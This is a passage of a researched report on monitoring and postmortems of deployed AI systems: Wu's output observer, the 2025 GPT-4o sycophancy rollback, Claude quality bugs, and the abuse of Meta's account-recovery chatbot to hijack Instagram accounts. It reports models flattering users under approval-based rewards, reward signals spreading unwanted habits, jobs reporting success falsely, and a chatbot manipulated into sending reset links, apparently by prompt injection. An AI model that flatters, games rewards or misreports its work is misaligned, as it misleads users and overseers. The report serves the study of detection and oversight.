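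The tests may still have been useful, because any failure they caught in time never entered the collection. The same problem affects Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, which found that the existing checks could have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. An incident counted only if the checks had missed it, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. The reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15 incidents, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. In 13 of the 15, the checks Wu added later could block at least half of the ways the same failure could recur.

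A mislabeled field also caused 67 checks to run empty instructions and pass automatically for months. Wu found this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check was supposed to detect and seeing the check pass anyway.

The 70% is a rough figure from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Silent failures also occur elsewhere. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, though the collection goes well beyond agents and includes a lawyer's filing with invented court cases. In one of the unnamed systems that Pandey describes, recommendations became highly repetitive while the usual accuracy measures stayed good. Confirming the problem took one to two weeks and a deliberate check of how varied the recommendations were.

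### An observer with its rules fixed in advance

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that reads the system's output each morning and looks for fail-plausible reports. It first applies five fixed rules, each based on past incidents. One looks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another looks for weak sources presented as certain. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the text. Wu added this requirement after an earlier version reported a defect that didn't exist.

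Wu wanted to avoid activating the observer just because its builders were eager to use it. Before looking at the shadow data, Wu set three conditions:

- The observer had no unrepaired fault that would keep causing false alarms.
- It had either caught at least one real failure or gone through a period with no alarms.
- It cost almost nothing on quiet days.

Even a disconnected observer could have met these conditions, because it would have raised no false alarms, gone through a quiet period and cost nothing. Wu accepted the risk of activating an observer that wasn't useful because changing one setting would return it to shadow mode.

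Wu also froze a plan for analyzing the live results. It defined which days counted and how to judge whether an alarm was right. Under the plan, Wu had to count a failure as a miss if a person found it first, and report a quiet period as an absence of evidence. The paper's summary says the plan was frozen before the live period began, but the date it gives, July 31, is five days after the first live day. Wu states that nobody had read that period's data when the plan was frozen.

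Wu tested the detectors by disabling them one at a time and checking that the failure each was meant to catch then got through. It did in all six tests, so none was an empty check like the earlier 67.

### What it caught and what it missed

A program that reads finished text could fully detect only three of the 24 recorded incidents and partly detect another five. The other 16 left no misleading text to read, for example because a job had never run or a process had died.

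The five rules caught all six recorded examples in the test set and flagged none of the four sound texts. They missed all four held-out examples, which were kinds of fabrication Wu had written no rule for, such as a made-up conference acceptance. Four cases are very few, but a detector that caught half of all new kinds would miss four in a row only about 6% of the time. In normal use, the language model couldn't have caught these examples either, because it receives a text only after a rule has flagged it.

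In shadow mode, the observer recorded its alarms in a separate part of the daily report, where they didn't affect quality scores or alert anyone. Its first run raised a false alarm about star ratings, which about ten sources repeated for good reason. The alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer raised no alarms over the next 26 days. It went live in late July and raised none on the 12 usable days of the live period.

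Wu therefore gives no figure for precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Even if fail-plausible reports had continued at the spring's rate of four in eight weeks, there was about a 42% chance that none would occur in 12 days.

By October 5, the observer had produced another 56 daily records without an alarm. At the spring's rate, one would expect about four fail-plausible reports in that time. Wu's new defenses may have made such reports rarer, but hadn't eliminated them. On August 18, the operator noticed that a nightly summary had invented a label for source reliability and rated a social-media source as established industry practice. None of the observer's rules could detect this. It would have counted as a miss under the frozen plan, although it came after the period the plan covered. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

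The operator also noticed that nearly all the citations in a nightly summary came from one month. The first repair passed all 22 of its new tests but only moved the bias to the other end of the archive. In September, an unrelated question revealed that two jobs had saved 327 notes without their contents over about five months and reported success for every one.

All of this evidence comes from one person's system. Claude helped build the observer, write up the incidents and draft both papers. No independent reviewer labeled the incidents. The code and records are public, so outsiders can rerun the tests on stored examples, but they would largely have to trust the judgments about what counted as a failure.

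### The observer's own ten failures

Wu kept the same kind of incident log for the observer and the daily job it belonged to. By the end of the study, the log had ten entries.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It checked three disabled jobs and shared no scores for five days | A person followed up an outdated warning in its report |
| It read the start of an intact document and reported the document as cut off | A person checked the document |
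| Preview runs changed the real records | Code audit |
| For about two months, automated tests added invented failures to the real score history | Check before activation |
| It never loaded the file containing its on/off setting | Check before activation |
| In live mode, it added alarms too late to affect the scores | Code audit on the first live day |
| It displayed the judge's confidence that a text was sound as confidence that it was false | Same audit |
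| It would have recorded success even when it failed to save its report | Code audit |
| It twice reported a working filter for duplicates as broken | A person doubted its reports |
| It didn't recognize several kinds of job failure | Code audit |

The false reports about the duplicate filter came in early July, during the 26 days that Wu counts as clean, but they didn't affect the count because they came from a different detector in the same job.

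The disconnected on/off setting would have been the most embarrassing fault to miss, because the observer would have stayed in shadow mode after Wu switched it on, and the quiet days that followed would have looked exactly the same. Twenty-six days of watching for alarms had revealed neither this fault nor the invented failures in the score history. Wu found both while preparing to activate the observer, by checking that the switch was connected and that the data were genuine.

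Shadow mode exposed the false alarm about star ratings, which depended on what real sources looked like. It couldn't expose the fault in how live alarms affected the scores, because it leaves that step out, just as the furniture shop's shadow run leaves out the payment. That fault lasted a day, and Wu's deliberate faults didn't cover it either, since those tests used stored texts outside the live system. Planting a known false digest in the live system right after activation would probably have exposed it immediately.

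### Two other measured shadow runs

A quiet period is easier to interpret when researchers know which faults are present. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) planted faults in upgrades to a simulated robot arm, then put the upgrades through isolated tests followed by a shadow stage. Of the detections, 60% came from the isolated tests and 40% from the shadow stage. Only the shadow stage revealed that some upgrades retried failed actions too often, because the excess retries depended on the timing of live inputs.

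The researchers also calculated that without the shadow stage, the share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behavior would have risen from zero to 6.2%, while the arm's success rate would have barely changed (67.7% against 67.2%). A company that tracked only task success would have seen little reason to keep the stage. However, the 40% depends on which faults the researchers chose to plant, and their "live" inputs were also simulated.

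*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) tested a policy that saves money by limiting how many tools an agent may use. In shadow mode, the policy broke none of the monitored limits, though its fallback behavior differed between environments. A replay of past interactions showed that the policy gave too few tools to 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed them, even while staying within its overall limits. A repair cut this share to 1.0% but also reduced the estimated savings from 47.2% to 34.9%. The shadow run couldn't confirm either savings figure because the agent never worked under the policy's limits.

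## Two model updates whose faults got through: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A company's agent can also get worse when the model it runs on changes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their models worse, then published postmortems explaining what went wrong and why their checks missed it.

### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more **sycophantic**, meaning it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

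The rollout was complete by Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

The three-day detection delay was short, but OpenAI had reached full release in about one day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the one-day gradual rollout protected hardly any of them.

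OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before that Thursday. Its offline evaluations, tests on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

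OpenAI then ran a small **A/B test**, which compares users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. In these tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the product. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of these vague impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

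The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had them every time, the doubts carried little information. Still, following them up would have taken little work. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations felt off and had both versions answer a few dozen more like them. It also knew enough before the release to write a test in which a user proposes a plainly bad plan and a second model checks whether GPT-4o objects.

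### How a measure of approval can favor a fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and it still wins narrowly at 30%. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. An engineer who tested a rise from 20% to 30% would have seen nothing wrong, and neither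 would a colleague who separately tested another change of similar size. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have pushed the model toward flattery.

People rate a reply when they read it, long before they find out whether the candles sell. Ratings still help reveal many faults, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they don't reveal faults that people enjoy.

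The A/B test then used, in part, the same kind of rating that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would score well because of that fault. The furniture shop would have the same problem if it judged its refund agent by customer ratings.

More traffic would have made the A/B test more misleading. Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's replies and 62% of the new version's because it flatters them. With 1,000 ratings for each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, so a careful team might hesitate to launch. With 100,000 ratings each, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the team would confidently launch the worse model.

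After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give direct feedback. This could have helped here, because a written comment can describe a problem that a thumbs-up can't. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one, so users who found ChatGPT more agreeable had no notice that the model had changed.

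### Three faults in Claude at once

Anthropic's problems that summer were less uniform and took longer to find. In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed the systems that run the Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google (whose chips are called TPUs), and aims for the same quality on all of them.

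| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context window | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | about 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (August 31) |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | no figure given |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next piece of text | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks from late August; also Opus 3 | no figure given |

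The second fault put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The third affected how the software chose each piece of text. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them, but a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, made this method go wrong. As a result, the system "selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

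The routing fault, which began on August 5, had the longest detection delay. Anthropic's running notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), indicates that the investigation opened about four weeks later, in the first week of September. The corrupted output took three to eight days to stop, depending on the model. Anthropic listed the fault in Haiku 3.5 as resolved after about ten days but did not add Opus 3 to the affected models until September 12.

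Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's own checks detected them. By late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions before and after model releases, found that the share of talk about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after Claude 4.1 came out. Some of that rise may have been ordinary disappointment with a new model, which the study can't separate from complaints caused by the faults.

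Anthropic had a reason to be slow to believe such complaints. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be wrong. A company that investigated all of them would spend much of its time looking for faults that don't exist.

### Why the canaries and tests raised no alarm

According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company's engineers normally try changes on small canary groups first, and also run benchmarks and spot checks. But Anthropic's measurements were poor at detecting occasional bad answers. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A coding agent might write a broken line, see the error message and fix it. The agent would pass the test, but a user would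 have seen the mistake and waited longer for the result.

The routing fault also became much more common from August 29, more than three weeks after it first appeared, so a canary release in early August couldn't have shown how widespread it would become.

The fault was also hard to detect in average success rates. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 90% of tasks but at only 70% of those sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls from 90% to 89.84%. Anthropic would need to grade about 555,000 tasks in each group to detect a drop that small when comparing two versions, using the usual statistical error rates. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,600 tasks in each group would be enough.

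Anthropic had plenty of traffic, but a person or a program has to grade each task. Dividing the results by server type would have been far more efficient. Comparing 90% with 70% directly takes only about 60 graded tasks per group, even when very few requests go to the wrong server.

Engineers can also learn more from the same test by comparing answers question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test from 1947 for this. Even servers that work properly give different answers to some questions, so the method checks whether one server is wrong more often than the other on those questions.

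Suppose a healthy server and a suspect one answer the same 10,000 questions and each gets about half right. On 1,000 of the questions, only one server is right. The suspect server is wrong on 550 of these and the healthy one on 450, so the suspect server is one percentage point less accurate overall. If the engineers treat the two scores as unrelated samples, a drop that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so they might ignore it. If they look only at the 1,000 disagreements, the result is like getting at least 550 heads in 1,000 coin tosses, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. With this method, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon could confirm accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

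But such a test has to reach the faulty servers, and Anthropic's customers can't choose which server answers them. If the furniture shop had sent 200 test refunds a day to Sonnet 4 in early August, one or two a day would have gone to the wrong servers. The shop couldn't have distinguished a bad answer or two from the agent's usual variation.

A simpler test might have found the compiler bug. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic's published code for reproducing the bug only prints the results and doesn't check them automatically. Comparing the fast method's choices with the exact answer, on the chips Anthropic used, could have detected the bug without anyone judging the quality of a reply. But the bug had been hidden in the compiler, so engineers would have needed to distrust a tool they normally rely on.

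### Overlapping faults and private conversations

In the last week of August, all three faults were active, causing different symptoms on different models and chips. Anthropic described the resulting complaints as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". When there is only one fault, engineers can look for what changed on the day it began. With three, accurate reports of stray characters and of agents that seemed less capable appeared to contradict each other.

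Fixing one fault also didn't end the complaints. On August 28, Anthropic undid a change to its serving software for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours, and the dates of the change match those of the model's corrupted output. But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for several more days, and the other two faults continued. One Reddit user in the study complained that Anthropic had closed its incident reports while answers were still getting worse. On September 9, the company announced that it had resolved two separate faults, but its postmortem eight days later described three.

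Engineers also couldn't simply read the bad conversations, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can look at what users write, especially if the user hasn't reported the conversation as feedback. These controls protect users, but they also mean the company may know that people are unhappy without having an example it can reproduce. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

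More traffic would therefore have helped Anthropic very little, though for a different reason than at OpenAI. Users clearly favored the flattering GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave their feedback more weight than its testers' correct doubts. User responses to Claude did reflect the faults, but Anthropic either wasn't measuring them or was using averages that hid the problem.

### What later postmortems reveal about the new procedures

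OpenAI soon had a similar puzzle with Codex, its coding agent. Users had been complaining since a new model launched in mid-September 2025, but OpenAI saw nothing unusual in its own use of Codex or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account, describes how the company investigated anyway.

OpenAI's team built a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The command partly avoids Anthropic's privacy problem, because users choose which conversations to send. The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup that customers had and tested each type of hardware separately. Some older machines did slightly worse, so the team removed them.

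It found no single large fault. One of the smaller faults made the model switch languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A canary of a few thousand sessions would almost certainly include a fault that common, but it could easily go unnoticed in the main product measures.

Another OpenAI postmortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a harmless fault with a similar cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar with them, and staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin", and they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company didn't find this alarming at the time.

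Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI finally traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward signal used to train this personality had given higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to replies without the personality. As with GPT-4o, a signal meant to reward a desirable quality had also reinforced unwanted behavior.

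OpenAI's staff noticed the habit immediately when they tested the next model, GPT-5.5, in Codex, and they added an instruction to suppress it. Training had started before anyone found the cause, so it was too late to change it. This is some evidence that OpenAI now acts on what hands-on testing finds, but goblins are a weak test of the promise to block launches, since few people would delay a model over them. OpenAI now at least measures whether its models encourage emotional dependence, a fault closer to sycophancy, although its replay test missed the rise in this behavior in GPT-5.4.

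In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had introduced its new procedures, users again complained that Claude was getting worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its coding agent, Claude Code, and related products.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What the checks had found |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much faster answers |
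| Deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing |
| Told the model to keep its answers short | April 16–20 | Nothing at first; a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

Again, three faults overlapped, and users noticed what the company's tests and staff had missed. The longest fault lasted 34 days, slightly longer than the routing fault in 2025. Users were angrier this time. Fortune (2026) reported that some had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

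Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the systems that run its models were unaffected, and the problem didn't reach companies that used Claude through its API. This was an improvement on 2025, when the API was affected too. The quick confirmation is consistent with better monitoring of the model servers, though Anthropic doesn't say what made it possible.

The first change resembles the GPT-4o decision. Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss of quality, which the company accepted to make responses faster because some users had complained that the program seemed to freeze. But users preferred the slower, better answers. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default.

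The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, to make resuming cheaper. The bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

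Anthropic could reasonably have tested for this, because the change dealt specifically with sessions left idle for an hour. An engineer could have simulated the hour and then checked several later turns instead of one. When Anthropic later asked its newer model, Opus 4.7, to review the faulty code with all the relevant files, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic tested the third change internally for weeks, but reverted it within four days of release. The 3% drop was ten times the smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues could confirm, so Anthropic could have detected it, but its usual set of tests did not include the right one.

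Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests after every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get, as OpenAI had done with Codex six months earlier. For any change that might sacrifice intelligence for another benefit, it will also add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before the company extends it to more users. That rule would cover the lower reasoning setting, but it might not have covered the deleted reasoning, because the engineers who wrote that change thought they were only saving money.

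## Meta's account-recovery assistant and 44 days of misuse

In the spring of 2026, attackers used an AI support tool from Meta, which owns Instagram, to take over other people's Instagram accounts. People who used GPT-4o or Claude during the faulty weeks of 2025 saw the bad answers themselves, but the owners of these accounts took no part in the attackers' conversations with the tool. Many probably found out only when they could no longer log in.

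### How Meta released the assistant

Stolen accounts were an old problem for Meta. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), the New York attorney general's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023, and 128 in January 2024 alone. One user quoted in the letter said they had tried every channel and that Meta "categorically does not respond to letters".

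On December 4, 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* announced a test of an AI support assistant. Facebook users worldwide could ask it for help with recovering an account or changing their settings. On March 19, 2026, Meta released the assistant on Facebook and Instagram wherever its Meta AI chatbot was available. The assistant could answer questions on both apps, but for the time being it could carry out some requests, including password resets, only on Facebook.

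Helping people who can't log in is riskier, because the assistant has to deal with someone who hasn't yet proved who they are. Meta started this part more cautiously, with "select cases in the US and Canada" for both Facebook and Instagram accounts, and said more countries would follow soon (Meta, 2026). It didn't say which cases it had selected, how many people they covered, or what results, if any, it required before widening the release.

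### What went wrong

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the fault. Someone locked out of an Instagram account could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link. The system should have refused if the email address didn't belong to the account, but because of a bug, it failed to check this properly and sent links to addresses that had never been connected with the account.

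Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. An intruder could then read private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to affected users, adds that the intruder might have got into any Facebook or Threads account connected to the Instagram one.

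The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. It dates the breach from April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later, for an average of about 460 accounts a day. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper limit because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners, so even afterward it apparently couldn't always tell owners from intruders. The total is presumably an upper limit too.

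Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, gives a higher figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, roughly 20,000 of which attackers compromised. The larger number may include accounts whose passwords changed but which nobody entered, since Meta's count leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication. But Android Authority also mentions thousands more people who temporarily lost control of their profiles or had their usernames changed, and those accounts would seem to count as compromised too.

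### Who noticed, and when

Outsiders may have known about the fault well before April 17. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that users of the messaging app Telegram had been discussing it since March. If so, they knew about it at least two months before Meta did. This doesn't contradict Meta's date, since people can discuss a fault without using it, but the company hasn't explained how it arrived at April 17.

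The misuse became public on the last weekend of May, when hackers put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reports that word of the method began spreading through several Telegram channels on May 31. The hackers also claimed to have stolen short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, appeared on Monday, June 1.

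Meta hasn't said how it found the fault on May 31. The timing suggests that the defaced accounts or the Telegram posts alerted the company, though an internal alarm could also have gone off that day. Attackers who steal usernames to sell have reason to keep their method quiet, so the delay might have been longer if all of them had been after money and none had defaced famous accounts for attention.

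Meta's letter states that the company disabled the tool and canceled all outstanding links on the day it identified the misuse. However, The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) says that more users reported lost accounts on June 2, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Hackers in those channels were advertising stolen usernames, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Some owners may also have been slow to discover an earlier theft.

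### Whether the breached tool was the new assistant

In its letter, Meta calls the tool High Touch Support, or HTS. Meta's pages about the rollout never use that name, and the letter never mentions the Meta AI support assistant. Most journalists have assumed that HTS and the assistant are the same tool, as *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (this week in security) does.

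HTS and Meta's AI support assistant are at least closely related. Both helped people who couldn't log in, and according to Krebs on Security, the hackers' video showed the support assistant. But Android Authority reports that Meta paused only one experiment, in Instagram password recovery, and left its other AI support running. HTS was therefore probably the part of the assistant that dealt with locked-out Instagram users, or a service the assistant used. Meta hasn't confirmed either.

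If HTS was the "select cases" release, the fault went undetected for 44 days in a stage that was supposed to be small. Limiting the release also seems to have done little to confine the harm. Maine had 30 victims and Nebraska had 37, out of a combined population of about 3.4 million. At that rate, the United States and Canada would have had about 7,500 of the 20,225 victims. Two small states may not be typical, but the figures suggest that many victims lived outside the United States and Canada.

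This could happen because limiting who can use a recovery tool doesn't limit whose accounts they can name. At the furniture shop, a canary with 1% of the customers puts about 1% of the orders at risk, since customers normally ask about their own. In account recovery, one dishonest user can put thousands of other people at risk. Meta could have capped the damage by limiting the accounts instead, letting the tool reset passwords for only, say, a random 1% of them and refuse all other requests, whoever made them.

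### Why satisfied users could not reveal the fault

In its March announcement, Meta reported that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a positive experience. That feedback came before the first misuse Meta has dated, and presumably much of it came from the Facebook test. Later feedback from Instagram wouldn't have revealed the misuse either, because only the person in the conversation can rate it.

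Three hypothetical people ask for a reset. The first gives the address on file and gets a link. The second also owns her account but has lost access to the address on file, so she gives a new one. The system should refuse, but it sends her a link, and she is delighted. The third is a thief, and the same fault gives him the link he wanted.

Suppose 99,000 honest people and 1,000 thieves use the tool, and 80% of the honest people are satisfied. If all the thieves are satisfied, the overall satisfaction rate is 80.2%, slightly higher than it would be without them. Users of GOV.UK Chat could check its answers against the official guidance, but even careful users of Meta's tool had no way to know that someone else's account had been stolen.

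Reading transcripts would not have helped much more, because a transcript of a locked-out person typing an email address looks the same whether or not the address is theirs. A reviewer would have had to look up the account to see the problem.

The victims had evidence, but it was scattered. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said she received several reset requests before someone changed her password without her knowledge. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that she recovered her account in five to ten minutes. Others, however, told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. Any complaints they filed would have been mixed with those from people who had lost accounts in other ways, such as through stolen passwords. To connect the cases, someone at Meta would have had to check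 how each lost account had last been reset.

### What caused the breach

Meta maintains in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) instead blames the use of a language model. He expects that Meta has blocked this trick, but argues that many others exist, that nobody can block them as a class, and that such chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job.

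The letter's description of the fault supports Meta on one point. Comparing two email addresses is a task for ordinary software, and a web form with the same bug would have sent the same links. Experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection, in which someone words a message so that a model disregards its instructions. But if the letter is accurate, the attackers may not have needed to do that. Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, and faults Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole recovery process.

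The claim that the tool worked properly is harder to accept. According to the same letter, the vulnerability was in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", and disabling the tool also disabled the faulty code. To someone who has lost an account, it doesn't matter which program skipped the check. If Meta intended the tool to pass along any address it received, it was relying on another component to reject the wrong ones. In that case, Meta either never tested whether that component rejected them, tested it badly, or introduced the bug after testing.

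Meta's explanation fits the letter better than Schneier's, because a working check outside the model would have stopped these attacks however persuasive the attacker was. The explanation from Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift fits best. He told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

The furniture shop has the same choice to make about refunds. It can instruct its agent to refund only the card that paid, or it can build the payment system to reject any other card. A clever customer or a random mistake can lead the agent to break the instruction, but a payment system that rejects other cards would still block the refund. The people who completed purchases for Andon Labs' agents were a safeguard of this kind.

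Schneier's worry applies more to owners who have lost their old email address. They need a link sent to an address the account has never had, so a strict comparison rejects them. Somebody then has to decide whether they own the account, and an impostor can try to influence that decision. Meta's December announcement mentions an optional selfie video as further proof of identity, and a chatbot could guide people through a fixed procedure like that without much danger. Letting the model judge who sounded genuine would invite the manipulation Schneier describes, but nothing in the letter indicates that the model was making such judgments.

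### What would have found it sooner

Testing the permission check would have taken the least effort. An engineer would set up a test account, request a reset to an address that doesn't belong to it, and check whether a link goes out. A single request like this would probably have exposed the bug, while thirty thousand honest recoveries with the right address could all have gone well without revealing it.

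The engineer should send some of these requests directly to the software that issues the links, bypassing the chatbot. Otherwise the model might happen to refuse a suspicious request, which would hide the software's missing check. The test also has to run again after every change, since a change after the March release may have introduced the bug. If the bug was already there at release, a pre-release test could clearly have found it. Writing such a test didn't require unusual foresight, because Meta had known for years that people try to steal accounts.

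An alert could have caught what the test missed. If links may go only to addresses on file, the number sent anywhere else should be zero, and the first exception is serious enough to page someone at any hour. The alert would need to compare the addresses independently, because if it relied on the faulty check, it would miss the same errors.

If Meta meant to allow new addresses in some cases, the normal count would be above zero and the alert would have to be triggered by a rise. An extra 460 a day would stand out against a normal 50 but not against 50,000. With a normal count that high, Meta could have looked at what happened after the reset. Its March announcement described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by detecting the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of the stolen Instagram accounts must have shown at least some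 of these signs. But Meta was describing early tests, and it didn't say whether the system covered passwords changed through its own support tool.

In a hostile pilot, Meta would have invited security researchers to try to take over one another's test accounts. An ordinary staff pilot could easily have missed the bug, because employees would mostly have recovered their own accounts and given the correct address. The vending machine at the Wall Street Journal also seemed sound until users tried to break it. If the bug arrived with the March 19 release and Telegram users were discussing it that month, outsiders found it in less than two weeks, and paid testers might have found it at least as quickly.

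Before sending a link to a new address, Meta's system could also have written to the old one and waited a day for the owner to object. A single objection would have prevented one theft and given Meta an early warning of the rest. But honest people who were already locked out would have had to wait an extra day, and Meta was advertising an assistant that typically responded in under five seconds.

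### After the shutdown

In its June 5 letter, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. By June 12, the company was telling users it had fixed the bug. Android Authority reports that, according to internal documents, employees were already discussing how to handle similar breaches in the future.

It isn't clear whether High Touch Support ever came back, and there seems to be no public announcement of a relaunch. In September 2026, Meta described its help for logged-out users as starting with "select cases in the U.S. and Canada", the same wording as in March. The company may have restored the tool, continued other parts of the limited release without it, or not updated the page.

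No regulator appears to have announced a penalty. The filings in Maine and Nebraska are Meta's own breach notifications, and neither contains a state finding on whether the company had tested the tool adequately.

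## Chatbots that promised what the company would not honor

When a chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer sees the promise and may save a screenshot, whereas the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts never saw the conversations that harmed them. But the customer has no reason to complain until the company refuses to pay. In the best-documented case, a passenger took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

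### The bereavement fare

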